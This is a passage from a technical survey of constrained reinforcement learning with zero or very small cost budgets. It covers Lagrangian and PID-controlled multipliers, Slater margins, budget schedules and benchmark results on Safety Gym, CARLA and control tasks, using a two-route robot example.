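Two variants did worse. The first omitted the maximum, so retreating from a hazard cancels the cost of approaching it. By our calculation, the undiscounted total depends only on the distance to the nearest hazard at the start and end of the episode, so driving straight across a hazard adds nothing to it. Neither algorithm eliminated violations with this cost. The second variant assigned a cost of 1 to every step that didn't take the robot away from the nearest hazard. It brought CPO to zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian close to zero, but the reward collapsed for both.

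He and colleagues then searched for an extra cost to add to the hazard cost. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that took the robot's obstacle sensor readings as input. They started with 50 random candidates and trained a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on each. They kept the 10% of candidates whose agents had the lowest hazard cost and randomly altered their parameters to produce the next generation. No candidate in the first generation eliminated violations. Once more than 10% of a generation did, they selected among those candidates by reward. The search took about 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards.

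The winning cost was tested over five random seeds. Both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO converged to zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with different tasks or obstacles, though they lost some reward. Neither did so without the added cost. Both also reached zero when a wheeled car replaced the original simple robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, while CPO learned nothing useful with or without the added cost.

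The best-performing cost acted as a buffer zone, with high values just outside each hazard. A hand-built buffer also eliminated violations but earned much less reward.

A restored Slater margin can't explain this success, because the added cost makes the limit harder to meet. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which is always above zero, so every policy has a positive cost and the problem with a zero limit is infeasible. The training curves are consistent with this. Neither algorithm brought the sum of the two costs to zero, but the hazard cost quickly reached zero, and the remaining cost came from the buffer, where it did no harm. The buffer therefore gives both an earlier signal and some room for error, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

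### A multiplier for each state

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried a different kind of early warning. Their algorithm, safe set actor-critic, uses a *safety index* that combines the robot's distance from an obstacle with its speed of approach. With the settings from their experiments, the index is

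$$\phi = 0.04 + \delta_{\min}^2 - \delta^2 - \dot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the distance, $\delta_{\min}$ the smallest safe distance and $\dot\delta$ the rate at which the distance changes. The constraint applies at every step: the next value of the index must not exceed the larger of its current value and zero.

For example, if the smallest safe distance is 0.3, a robot standing still 0.5 from the obstacle has an index of $\phi = -0.12$. If it is moving towards the obstacle at a speed of 0.2 from the same distance, $\phi$ is $0.08$, and the constraint no longer allows $\phi$ to rise, although the robot is still well outside the danger zone.

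One network learns from recorded transitions how each action changes the index at the next step, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the robot's dynamics. Another network gives a separate multiplier for each state, so the multiplier can be large at a dangerous corner without increasing everywhere else. The earlier calculations used a single multiplier for the whole building.

Ma and colleagues compared this algorithm with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian in four Safety Gym environments, using five seeds and a threshold of zero. Their algorithm caused a few violations early in training and then none, while the other three kept causing a small number. It earned less total reward than some of the others, partly because the robots trained with those methods drove through hazards to save time. They also tested a method that corrects unsafe actions just before the robot takes them,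 which earned a similar reward but learned more slowly.

They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming that the environment is deterministic, every starting state has some action satisfying the constraint, and the parameters of the multiplier network stay within a bounded set. The last assumption rules out the unlimited growth that a zero budget can cause.

Unlike the hazard cost, the index can be negative. For the stationary robot, whose index is $-0.12$, the constraint only requires the next value to be at most zero, so the robot can satisfy it strictly and the multiplier for that state can fall again. The method thus provides a denser signal and restores a margin in many states. It also uses a different underlying learning algorithm from the three it outperformed, so the comparison doesn't show which change eliminated the violations.

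In a driving simulation of a left turn at an intersection, the algorithm still incurred a cost in about 0.5% of cases. Ma and colleagues traced these cases to other cars hitting the controlled car after it had stopped. As with the robot on the wet slope, part of the cost was outside the agent's control.

### Current algorithms at a zero limit

Most researchers still test with positive limits. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, reports results at a limit of 25. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses limits of 25, 15 and 5. Zero limits are more common in work based on another benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), where CPO and Lagrangian methods also struggled to reach zero violations when the limit was zero. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) both set the limit to zero for every safe algorithm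 they compare on GUARD.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran the broadest recent test with a cost limit of zero in *SB-TRPO*. They compared their own algorithm with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five seeds. They report the share of episodes with no violation and the *safe reward*, which counts an episode's reward as zero if the episode contains a violation. The table gives both measures for three of the algorithms.

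| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 86%, reward 7.5 | 99%, reward 0.96 | 99%, reward 7.5 |
| Point robot, push | 59%, reward −0.29 | 77%, reward −1.2 | 79%, reward 0.33 |
| Car, push | 65%, reward −0.13 | 93%, reward −1.3 | 71%, reward 0.38 |
| Point robot, goal | 47%, reward 1.3 | 86%, reward −1.3 | 68%, reward 1.6 |
| Car, goal | 45%, reward 1.2 | 82%, reward −0.73 | 66%, reward 1.4 |
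| Hopper, speed limit | 58%, reward 510 | 100%, reward 880 | 100%, reward 860 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 57%, reward 18 | 99%, reward −3.8 | 98%, reward 48 |

An ordinary algorithm can now earn a high reward on the hopper task with the cost limit set to zero. On the push and goal tasks, no algorithm in the comparison came close to perfect safety. CPO was often the safest of the three in the table, but largely because it did so little. In videos of the circle task, it moved back and forth near the centre instead of driving round. The comparison includes neither the cost found by He and colleagues nor the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether either would eliminate violations on these harder tasks.

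Even the 100% figures do not establish that the violation rate is zero. They come from the last 50 training episodes for each seed, 250 in all. If these were independent runs of a single policy, seeing no violations would show only that the true rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

Wagner and colleagues explain CPO's low reward with a small example that closely matches the kitchen rule. Suppose the robot at first picks up the chemical half the time and sometimes carries it through the kitchen. It can lower its cost by avoiding the kitchen while carrying the chemical, or by picking it up less often. The best safe policy always picks up the chemical and takes the corridor. But every pick-up still risks a trip through the kitchen, so a recovery step never makes pick-ups more frequent.

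CPO also never leaves recovery in this example. The restriction to nearby policies keeps the probability of every action above zero, so the exact expected cost never reaches zero. By our calculation, the robot's final expected reward is at most 3, compared with 6 for the best safe policy. The missing margin directly reduces the reward here, but not safety. Under a small positive budget, CPO would eventually meet the limit and could begin to pick up the chemical more often.

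SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, which leaves room to improve the reward. For finite problems with exact values, Wagner and colleagues prove, without assuming a strictly feasible policy, that this converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward at that cost.

### Sparse signals, approximation or a missing margin

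At a limit of 25, a Slater margin was not enough to make these algorithms reliable. In Ji and colleagues' tables, CPO exceeded the limit in 12 of 20 navigation tasks and PPO-Lagrangian in 6. In all but one of those tasks, some other algorithm finished below 25, so a strictly feasible policy existed. The same causes could also produce failures at a limit of zero.

Wagner and colleagues reason similarly. In their results, algorithms with and without a multiplier all fall short on the harder tasks, so Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the gap to sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates, which affect every method. They also see a problem specific to Lagrangian methods at a zero limit, where the policy is left unsafe if the multiplier is too small and stays overcautious if the multiplier has risen too far.

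Some of the older algorithms were also run with the limit raised to 15. On the point robot's goal task, CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 86% to 69%, while its safe reward rose from −1.3 to 0.29. On the swimmer task, the share fell from 99% to 0.1%. But a limit of 15 permits violations as well as providing a margin, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the margin.

The main version of SB-TRPO estimates costs directly from complete episodes, without critics, so errors in a learned cost critic can't explain its remaining violations. Adding critics at the same setting lowered the share of safe episodes on the point robot's goal task from 68% to 51%, but raising the required cost reduction from 75% to 80% brought it back to 69%. Function approximation could still contribute to the violations, because the policy is a neural network. The policy also adds random noise to every action,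 and the safety figures include violations caused by that noise because they come from training episodes.

Liu and colleagues provide evidence that a constraint without a margin can even be useful. They noticed that ordinary multipliers fall once the policy is safe, which can let it become unsafe again. To prevent this, they add a second constraint. When the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, the algorithm searches for a safer action nearby, and the average size of this correction must be zero. Since the size can't be negative, this constraint has no margin and its multiplier can never fall. With the main cost limit at 25, one version of the algorithm had an average cost of 0.0 over 500 test episodes on two of the five speed-limit tasks. On the three navigation tasks, its average cost was between 12.6 and 14.4.

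### Differences from automaton-derived costs

None of these benchmarks uses a cost that depends on what the robot did earlier. Their hazards are dangerous whenever the robot enters them, but the kitchen is dangerous only after a pick-up. The cost found by He and colleagues uses only obstacle-sensor readings, so it would penalise the robot near the kitchen door whether or not it was carrying the chemical. A buffer or a safety index for the kitchen rule would also need the automaton state as an input, and should apply only in the *carrying* state.

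Benchmark costs also occur much more often than a cost incurred once per episode. On the point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 42 per episode, and 53% of its episodes contained a violation, so unsafe episodes had an average cost of about 79. With an automaton that assigns cost only on entry to the violation state, each unsafe episode would have a cost of 1. At the same step size and share of unsafe episodes, the plain dual update would therefore raise the multiplier about 79 times more slowly with this cost.

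## Small positive budgets in theory and in experiments

A small positive budget gives the agent a strictly feasible policy and, in the two-route example, a single correct multiplier. But the best policy then breaks the rule exactly as often as the budget allows. In some experiments, training with a positive limit still left the cost far above that limit, even where a strictly feasible policy very probably existed.

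### The two-route problem with a positive budget

Suppose again that the safe route earns 0 and the shortcut earns 1 but breaks the rule with probability $p$. The budget is now $d$, with $0 < d < p$. A robot that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ earns $q$ and breaks the rule with probability $pq$. The budget allows any $q$ up to $d/p$, so the best policy earns $d/p$ and breaks the rule with probability exactly $d$. The Lagrangian is $q(1-\lambda p) + \lambda d$, and its highest value is

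$$g(\lambda) = \max(0,\ 1-\lambda p) + \lambda d.$$

This function falls with slope $-(p-d)$ below $1/p$ and rises with slope $d$ above it. Its only minimum is at $\lambda = 1/p$, where its value $d/p$ equals the best constrained reward. At a zero budget, the function was flat above $1/p$, so every larger multiplier was also optimal.

The safe route has zero cost, so the Slater margin is $\xi = d$. Replacing the unknown $J_r^*$ with the reward ceiling of 1 gives a bound of $1/d$ on the optimal multiplier. A designer who doesn't know $p$ can therefore cap the multiplier at $2/d$, or 2,000 for $d = 0.001$, knowing the cap is high enough.

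A cap of 2,000 is enough because the positive budget permits the risks that would have needed a larger multiplier. For example, a shortcut with $p = 0.0001$ needed a multiplier of 10,000 at a zero budget, but with $d = 0.001$ the robot may take that shortcut every time, so the correct multiplier is zero.

The harder examples change in the same way. For the robot that chooses its speed $x$ past the kitchen door and skids with probability $x^2$, the best speed is $\sqrt d$ and the optimal multiplier is $1/(2\sqrt d)$, which is 50 for $d = 0.0001$. For the endless series of shortcuts, any positive budget closes the duality gap, but only by letting the robot take a sufficiently safe shortcut every time.

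For $p = 0.01$ and $d = 0.001$, the best policy takes the shortcut on one delivery in ten and breaks the rule about a thousand times in a million deliveries.

As in the kitchen example, the multiplier alone doesn't produce this policy, because both routes are equally good at $\lambda = 1/p$. If each round of training finds the exact best policy, the robot always takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below $1/p$ and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above. The violation probability approaches the budget only when averaged over many rounds. Depending on when training stops, the last policy may have a violation probability of 0 or 0.01, ten times the budget.

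### Choosing the budget by its price

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the budget $d$ along with the policy. They prove that the best reward is a concave function of $d$ that never decreases as $d$ grows, and that the multiplier is the slope of this function. In the two-route problem, the function is a straight line with slope $1/p$ up to $d = p$, then flat at 1.

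To choose a budget, the designer sets a convex penalty for loosening the constraint. The algorithm then loosens the constraint until loosening it further would add no more reward than penalty. The theory requires a strictly feasible policy only for the loosened problem, so it also covers rules that no policy can satisfy exactly.

For the two-route problem, suppose a budget $d$ incurs a penalty of $\frac{k}{2}d^2$. By our calculation, the best choice is $d = 1/(kp)$, as long as this is below $p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 10^6$, the robot breaks the rule once in 10,000 episodes. The quadratic penalty on the multiplier with $\mu = 10^{-6}$ gives the same violation rate, and in general the two rates are exactly equal when $\mu = 1/k$. Penalising a large multiplier is therefore equivalent to allowing a positive budget with a quadratic penalty on its size. A penalty proportional to $d$ would instead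 reduce to a fixed penalty for each violation.

### Budgets as violation probabilities

A designer who writes $d = 0.001$ probably means one violation in a thousand episodes. The table shows what this budget permits under different ways of assigning cost to a violation, assuming violations always occur at the same step.

| Cost | Step of the violation | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Once, no discounting | Any | 0.001 |
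| Once, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 0.0027 |
| Once, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 500 | 0.15 |
| Once, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 700 | 1 |
| Every step in the violation state, episodes of 100 steps | 20 | 0.000012 |

With discounting, the robot can break the rule in every episode and stay within the budget, provided it does so after about step 690. To guarantee a violation probability of at most $\delta$ in episodes of up to $H$ steps, the designer would have to set $d = \delta\gamma^H$. For $\delta = 0.001$ and $H = 500$, $d$ is about 0.0000066, which makes the limit on early violations about 150 times stricter than intended.

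Some papers also multiply the discounted total by $1-\gamma$, as Zhang and colleagues do in the theory for their driving rules. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 0.001 on that scale equals a budget of 0.1 on the ordinary discounted total. A robot could then break the rule at the first step in one episode out of ten and stay within budget.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the conversion by stating the budget as a probability. In three simulated tasks, it requires that the total cost exceed a chosen level in at most 2% of episodes. When the experiments varied this percentage on one of the tasks, the measured rates settled at a quarter to half of the allowed rate. This margin presumably comes from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of reaching a level using only the mean and variance. By our calculation, the inequality is exact when the cost is either 0 or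 1 and the level is 1, so an automaton-derived cost might lose this margin.

A budget can also apply to a single run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a threshold for each step and replaces any action whose cost exceeds that threshold. If the threshold never exceeds the remaining budget, any budget below 1, such as 0.01, rules out every action that costs 1, just as a zero budget would.

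Whatever the scale, $d$ has to exceed the lowest reachable cost, which is 0.02 on the wet slope. A budget of 0.021 leaves a margin of only 0.001. The bound on the multiplier is the reward range divided by that margin, not by $d$, so with a reward range of 1 it is 1,000 instead of 48. A designer can estimate the lowest reachable cost by first training a policy to minimize cost alone. If that training doesn't find the best policy, the estimate will be too high and the budget looser than it needs to be.

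### Testing a policy against its budget

A positive budget can be tested. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, run a policy repeatedly and update a probability distribution over its violation rate. They start from a uniform distribution, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ episodes without a violation, the confidence that the rate is below $d$ is

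$$1 - (1-d)^{n+1}.$$

For 95% confidence, $n$ must be about $3/d$, or about 298 episodes for $d = 0.01$ and 2,994 for $d = 0.001$. A single violation raises the requirement to about $4.7/d$. At $d = 0$ the formula gives a confidence of zero for every $n$, so no number of violation-free episodes can certify that violations never occur.

A policy that uses its full budget, so that its true violation rate is $d$, has only about a 5% chance of completing $3/d$ episodes in a row without a violation. A policy with a rate of $d/10$ has a 74% chance. Someone who wants to certify a rate below 0.001 should therefore train with a stricter budget, perhaps 0.0001. In the two-route problem, this also reduces the reward to a tenth of its value.

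Belzner and Wirsing use the same confidence during training. While confidence is below the required 98%, the agent learns only to reduce cost. Above that level, reward gradually gains weight. Their constraints count collisions and allow one or four per episode, so they depend on the agent's history.

In the first of their two tasks, an agent follows a randomly moving particle without getting too close, and at least 85% of episodes must satisfy the constraint, which is a budget of 0.15. The measured share settled just above 85%, as one would expect when staying close brings more reward. In the second, an agent crosses a small grid with a moving obstacle, and the requirement is 90%, a budget of 0.10. Agents exceeded it easily because reaching the target quickly also reduces the chance of a collision. The final check ran for at most 1,000 episodes, so even if no episode had violated the constraint,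 the check could not have certified a violation rate below about 0.4%.

### Automaton costs with a limit of 25

Quint and colleagues used a much larger limit in their Safety Gym experiments, where they trained PPO-Lagrangian on 12 combinations of robot and task with a limit of 25 on expected total cost. If episodes lasted 100 steps and each step in the violation state incurred a cost of 1, the kitchen robot could break its rule in every episode and stay within this limit by waiting until step 76.

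Their automaton reads the distance to the nearest hazard, divided into ten bands, and records a violation on contact. One version of the agent receives the automaton's state as an extra input, while the baseline doesn't. With the extra input, total cost during training was lower in 11 of the 12 environments, and violations at the end of training were lower in 9. When the Point robot had to push a box, violations fell from 50% to 4% of the level under unconstrained PPO, while the return fell from 69% to 55%.

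Quint and colleagues report that the extra input was at least as good on both cost and return in 6 environments. Their table supports this count if cost is accumulated over training, but the count falls to 4 if cost is measured by violations at the end of training. Because Safety Gym's hazards don't depend on history, the automaton state serves mainly as a coarse measure of distance in these tests.

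The shaped cost from the same paper also depends on a positive limit. The potential $\Phi$ of an automaton state is

$$\Phi = \left(\tfrac12\right)^{\,T_v/T_0},$$

where $T_v$ is the expected number of steps until a violation and $T_0$ is the episode length divided by the limit. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, $T_0$ is 40. A state 40 steps from a violation then has a potential of 0.5, and a state 1,000 steps away has practically none.

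With a limit of 0.01, $T_0$ becomes 100,000 and the two potentials are 0.9997 and 0.993, so the warning signal almost vanishes. As the limit goes to zero, every state's potential goes to 1, so a designer with a small budget would have to choose $T_0$ separately. Quint and colleagues report that the method tolerates different choices of $T_0$. Even with the limit at 25, the shaped cost improved the return for a given cost only when the penalty was small and violations were frequent.

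Their Atari experiments do include rules that depend on history, such as one that forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. In these experiments they trained DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action and normally takes the action with the highest value, with a fixed penalty for each violation. In Breakout, the number of violations per 100 steps fell from 13.6 to 0.45. In Space Invaders, it fell only from 10.9 to 5.4, even with the penalty that gave the fewest violations.

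For a limit of exactly zero, Quint and colleagues block actions instead of using penalties. Before each move, the program checks where the automaton would go next and skips any action that would lead to a violation. There were no violations with the block in place. The Space Invaders agent had never needed to learn the rule, so when they removed the block after training, it broke the rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, more often than the agent trained without the constraint.

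### Driving rules with limits close to zero

Zhang and colleagues tested much smaller limits. Their algorithm, PPO-LTL, also gives the driving agent the automaton state as input. They trained each configuration in the driving simulator CARLA for 100,000 steps with three random seeds. The rows for limits of 0.02 and 0.1 are the two main configurations, and the others come from a sensitivity analysis.

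| Limit | Reported cost | Final $\lambda$ | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.229 ± 0.153 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.143 ± 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.273 ± 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.170 ± 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.395 ± 0.130 |

If cost and limit are on the same scale, the agents exceeded the three strictest limits by factors of about 60, 12 and 4. Collisions don't fall steadily as the limit gets stricter.

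The main result is a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 ± 0.115 for PPO without constraints. If the spreads are standard deviations over the three seeds, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The multipliers are the most puzzling part, because at $\lambda = 0.03$ a unit of cost has only 3% of the weight of a unit of reward, although the reported cost is far above the limit. The multiplier may have had too little time to rise. At a step size of 0.01, the largest in the sensitivity analysis, an excess of 0.23 raises $\lambda$ by 0.0023 per update, so $\lambda$ needs more than 400 updates to reach 1. A final value near zero also makes it doubtful that the multiplier caused the drop in collisions. The automaton state in the input may have helped by itself.

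In ZonesEnv, where a robot must visit coloured zones in a permitted order, the limits ran from 0.03 to 0.10. The final multiplier fell from 0.0072 to 0.0002 as the limit loosened. The theory predicts a fall, but the step size changed as well. The robot hit walls in 4.3% to 6.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% for unconstrained PPO. Wall collisions reduce the reward and are separate from the LTL rules. The ZonesEnv tables don't include how often PPO-LTL broke those rules.

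PPO-LTL's convergence theorem doesn't show that the agent obeys the rules. It caps the multiplier $\lambda$ at a fixed value $\Lambda$ and bounds how far, on average, the policy and the multiplier are from *stationarity*, a state in which neither update would change anything. For the multiplier, the bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more training. This term is of the order of the largest possible gap between cost and budget, which the multiplier's distance from stationarity can never exceed anyway.

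Exact stationarity would not guarantee that the robot meets its budget either. When $p = 0.0001$, the robot still always takes the shortcut, even with the multiplier at a cap of 1,000. If the budget is smaller than $p$, the dual update cannot raise the multiplier any further and the policy stays the same, so the point is stationary even though the robot exceeds its budget.

### A missed budget of 1%

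*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares a Lagrangian version of DQN with a method that overrides unsafe actions. The agent must balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. At each decision it picks a control and how long to hold it, with more reward for longer intervals. The cost is 1 when a one-step prediction puts the system outside its safe range. This cost depends only on the current state and action, so there is no automaton.

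The budget and the multiplier's step size were both 0.01. The table gives the share of decisions with a predicted violation, averaged over three seeds with 100 test episodes each.

| System | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.2% ± 4.0 | 42% ± 50 |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% ± 0.8 | 19% ± 30 |
| Planar quadrotor | 35% ± 5.8 | 66% ± 12 |

Even the best checkpoints exceeded the budget on two of the three systems, and by the end of training the average exceeded it on all three. On the pendulum, the spread was larger than the mean, which suggests that some seeds ended nearly safe while others failed almost completely.

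A missing Slater margin is an unlikely cause. A standard linear controller that updates at the shortest interval kept all three systems stable, so a policy with very few violations almost certainly existed. Haroon and colleagues point to the conflict between the soft penalty and the reward for long intervals. The choice of learning algorithm may matter too. A Lagrangian version of SAC, an algorithm with an entropy bonus, had no actual violations on a harder quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, though that result comes from a single seed.

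The budget of 1% of decisions is also looser than it sounds. A pendulum episode lasts 50 seconds, and the best checkpoint made a decision about every 0.3 seconds, so the budget allows between one and two predicted violations per episode.

### Budgets that shrink during training

A designer who wants a final budget of zero could start with a positive budget and tighten it, since training at zero from the start can work poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Lagrangian methods became unstable and earned little reward when the Safety Gym cost limit was 0 instead of the usual 25.

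The clearest evidence for gradual tightening comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Their target starts at the agent's current cost and approaches the final limit along a smooth curve. If the cost starts at $C_0$ and isn't yet changing, the target after time $t$ is

$$d_t = d + (C_0 - d)(1 + \kappa t)\,e^{-\kappa t},$$

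where $\kappa$ sets the speed. On a task in which a simulated racing car drives to a goal, their full method exceeded its limit in 33% of measurements during training. Without the schedule the figure was 65%. Speed mattered as well: raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.25 brought the figure back to 63%, so a fast schedule was hardly better than none.

With a final limit of zero, this target would stay positive at every finite time, so a strictly feasible policy would exist throughout if some policy can satisfy the rule. However, if the cost is already falling quickly at the start, the initial slope in the full formula can push the target below the final limit, which means a negative budget when $d = 0$.

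*Safety Modulation* (2025) lowers its cost limit linearly from 50 to 25 over the first 50 training epochs. Agents trained with the limit fixed at 25 earned less reward, most clearly on a harder navigation task, although each curve averages only three runs. The method scales the reward by a weight that falls to zero as the predicted cost reaches the limit $d$, and it uses no multiplier. The formula for the weight divides by $b^d - 1$, where $b$ is a constant, so it is undefined at $d = 0$.

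Other schedules respond to the agent's progress. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) adds an allowance for unsafe transitions early in training and later withdraws it. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. If both have settled and the cost is still too high, it lowers the budget in proportion to the excess. With a target of zero, this rule could only lower the budget, and repeated corrections could make it negative.

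*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) instead starts with a strict budget and loosens it towards the target, because stricter budgets had produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. This protects the environment while the agent learns, whereas a shrinking budget gives the agent more freedom to explore. The method can't start with a budget stricter than the target when the target is zero.

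For the plain dual update, we can calculate how much a shrinking budget allows. If update $k$ uses the budget $d_k$, adding up the updates gives

$$\sum_k J_{c,k} \ \le\ \sum_k d_k + \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta}.$$

The sum of the budgets limits both the extra cost during training and how far the multiplier can fall. A budget that starts at 0.1 and decays geometrically, halving every 100 updates, adds up to about 14.5. With $\eta = 1$, the multiplier can then fall by at most 14.5, which does little to correct an overshoot of 100. A budget of $0.1/\sqrt{k}$ adds up to about 200 over a million updates. This lets the multiplier fall further, but it also permits correspondingly more cost during training.

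## PID-controlled multipliers in theory and in experiments

A PID controller sets the multiplier from the running sum of past excess cost, as the ordinary dual update does, and adds terms for the current excess and its rate of change. These extra terms damp oscillations when the budget is positive. With a zero budget, they can reduce violations during training, but the running sum still never falls. A controller without a permanent sum lets violations return. The four experiments described below that compare PID with other updates all used budgets of 10 or more.

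### Integral control and its delay

Stooke and colleagues treat training as a control problem in which the multiplier is the control input used to regulate the cost to its target, the budget. The ordinary dual update is integral control. It sets the multiplier from the sum of past excess cost, which keeps growing for as long as the cost is above the budget. The multiplier therefore trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle and peaks only when the cost has come back down to the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost drops well below the budget, and the same delay lets it overshoot on the way up.

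The PID update first computes three quantities from the measured cost:

$$\Delta = \hat J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \Delta), \qquad D = \max(0,\ \hat J_c - \hat J_c^{\text{prev}}).$$

It then sets the multiplier to

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D D).$$

The designer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the PID update is the ordinary dual update with step size $K_I$. The proportional term $K_P\Delta$ reacts to an excess immediately and vanishes when the cost returns to the budget. The derivative term $K_D D$ responds only to rising cost, so it can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the budget. The integral term removes any steady excess that the other two would leave.

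The two-route problem shows how the proportional term damps an oscillation. Take a shortcut with $p = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.05, so the best policy takes the shortcut half the time. The policy uses the natural gradient with step size $\alpha = 0.1$. By our calculation, a small deviation $u$ of the policy parameter from its best value follows

$$\ddot u + b K_P\, \dot u + b K_I\, u = 0, \qquad b = \alpha p^2 q(1-q).$$

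This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $K_P$ supplying the friction. At $K_I = 1$ and $K_P = 0$, the policy oscillates about once every 400 updates and never settles. Raising $K_P$ to about 126 eliminates the oscillation. At a zero budget, the best policy has $q = 0$, so $b = 0$ and both the spring and friction terms disappear. Oscillation, the problem that PID control solves best, therefore does not arise at a zero budget.

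### Experiments in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on four Safety Gym tasks, with limits of 25 for a simple point robot, 50 for a car and between 50 and 200 for a four-legged robot. When the four-legged robot had to press buttons, adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. On all four tasks, proportional control lowered the total excess cost over a run for any $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

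The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot at a cost limit of 200. Two further tests raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100, and derivative control made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit.

All these limits were positive. The cost could therefore fall below the limit, and the integral could shrink again after an overshoot.

### The controller at a zero budget

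With $d = 0$, the integral $I$ can only grow, as in the ordinary update, so $K_I I$ is a lower bound on the multiplier. The proportional and derivative terms raise the multiplier above this bound while the robot is breaking the rule and vanish when it stops. A PID multiplier can therefore fall, but not below the level that the ordinary update would have reached from the same costs. *CSPO* (2026) describes the method as changing how the multiplier moves without changing the Lagrangian, though with more settings to tune. The set of permitted policies also stays the same, so there is still no Slater margin.

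The temporary penalties do help during training. The table repeats the earlier natural-gradient calculation for $p = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K_I = 1$, with a robot that initially takes the shortcut half the time. As before, the costs are exact and the update counts are approximate.

| | Integral only | With $K_P = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the shortcut | above 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Final multiplier | 20.7 | 11.2 |
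| Updates to reach 1 in 1,000 | 280 | 620 |
| Updates to reach 1 in 1,000,000 | 350 | 1,200 |

Because $K_I = 1$, the final multiplier also equals the total cost over training, so the proportional term nearly halves the number of violations. The proportional term penalises the shortcut from the first update, before the robot has learned to prefer it. The multiplier peaks at about 12.0 and then settles at 11.2, just above the threshold of 10, which leaves the reward with more weight in all the robot's other decisions. But a multiplier so close to the threshold pushes the robot away from the shortcut only weakly, so the probability of taking the shortcut takes longer to become very low.

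A scaling method from the same paper deals with the threshold itself. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the sizes of the two gradients,

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}.$$

In the two-route problem this ratio is $1/p$, so the threshold becomes $\lambda = 1$ for every shortcut, however rarely it breaks the rule. But the ratio depends on an estimate of the cost gradient, which can be zero in a batch without violations, and the ratio is then undefined. Smoothing it over several updates, as in the experiments, helps only if violations are frequent enough.

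### Proportional control on its own

If the integral is what makes the multiplier climb permanently, a designer might leave it out. With only the proportional term and a zero budget, $\lambda = K_P J_c$. Holding the multiplier at the threshold $1/p$ therefore takes a permanent violation probability of

$$J_c = \frac{1}{p K_P},$$

provided this is below $p$. Otherwise the robot always takes the shortcut. This is the same steady violation as under the quadratic penalty on the multiplier, with $K_P$ in place of $1/\mu$, so a gain of one million again leaves one violation in 10,000 episodes when $p = 0.01$. Any gain below 10,000 has no effect on the final policy.

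A general bound follows without a Slater margin. Suppose the policy is optimal for its own price $\lambda$. It then scores at least as much as the best safe policy, so $\lambda J_c$ can't exceed the extra reward that it earns by breaking the rule. Let $R$ be the most that any policy can gain in this way. Substituting $\lambda = K_P J_c$ gives

$$K_P J_c^2 \le R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad J_c \le \sqrt{R/K_P}.$$

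With $R = 1$ and a gain of one million, the violation probability is at most 0.001 for any $p$, so a designer who can accept that rate doesn't need to know how risky the shortcut is. A rate of exactly zero would need an infinite gain.

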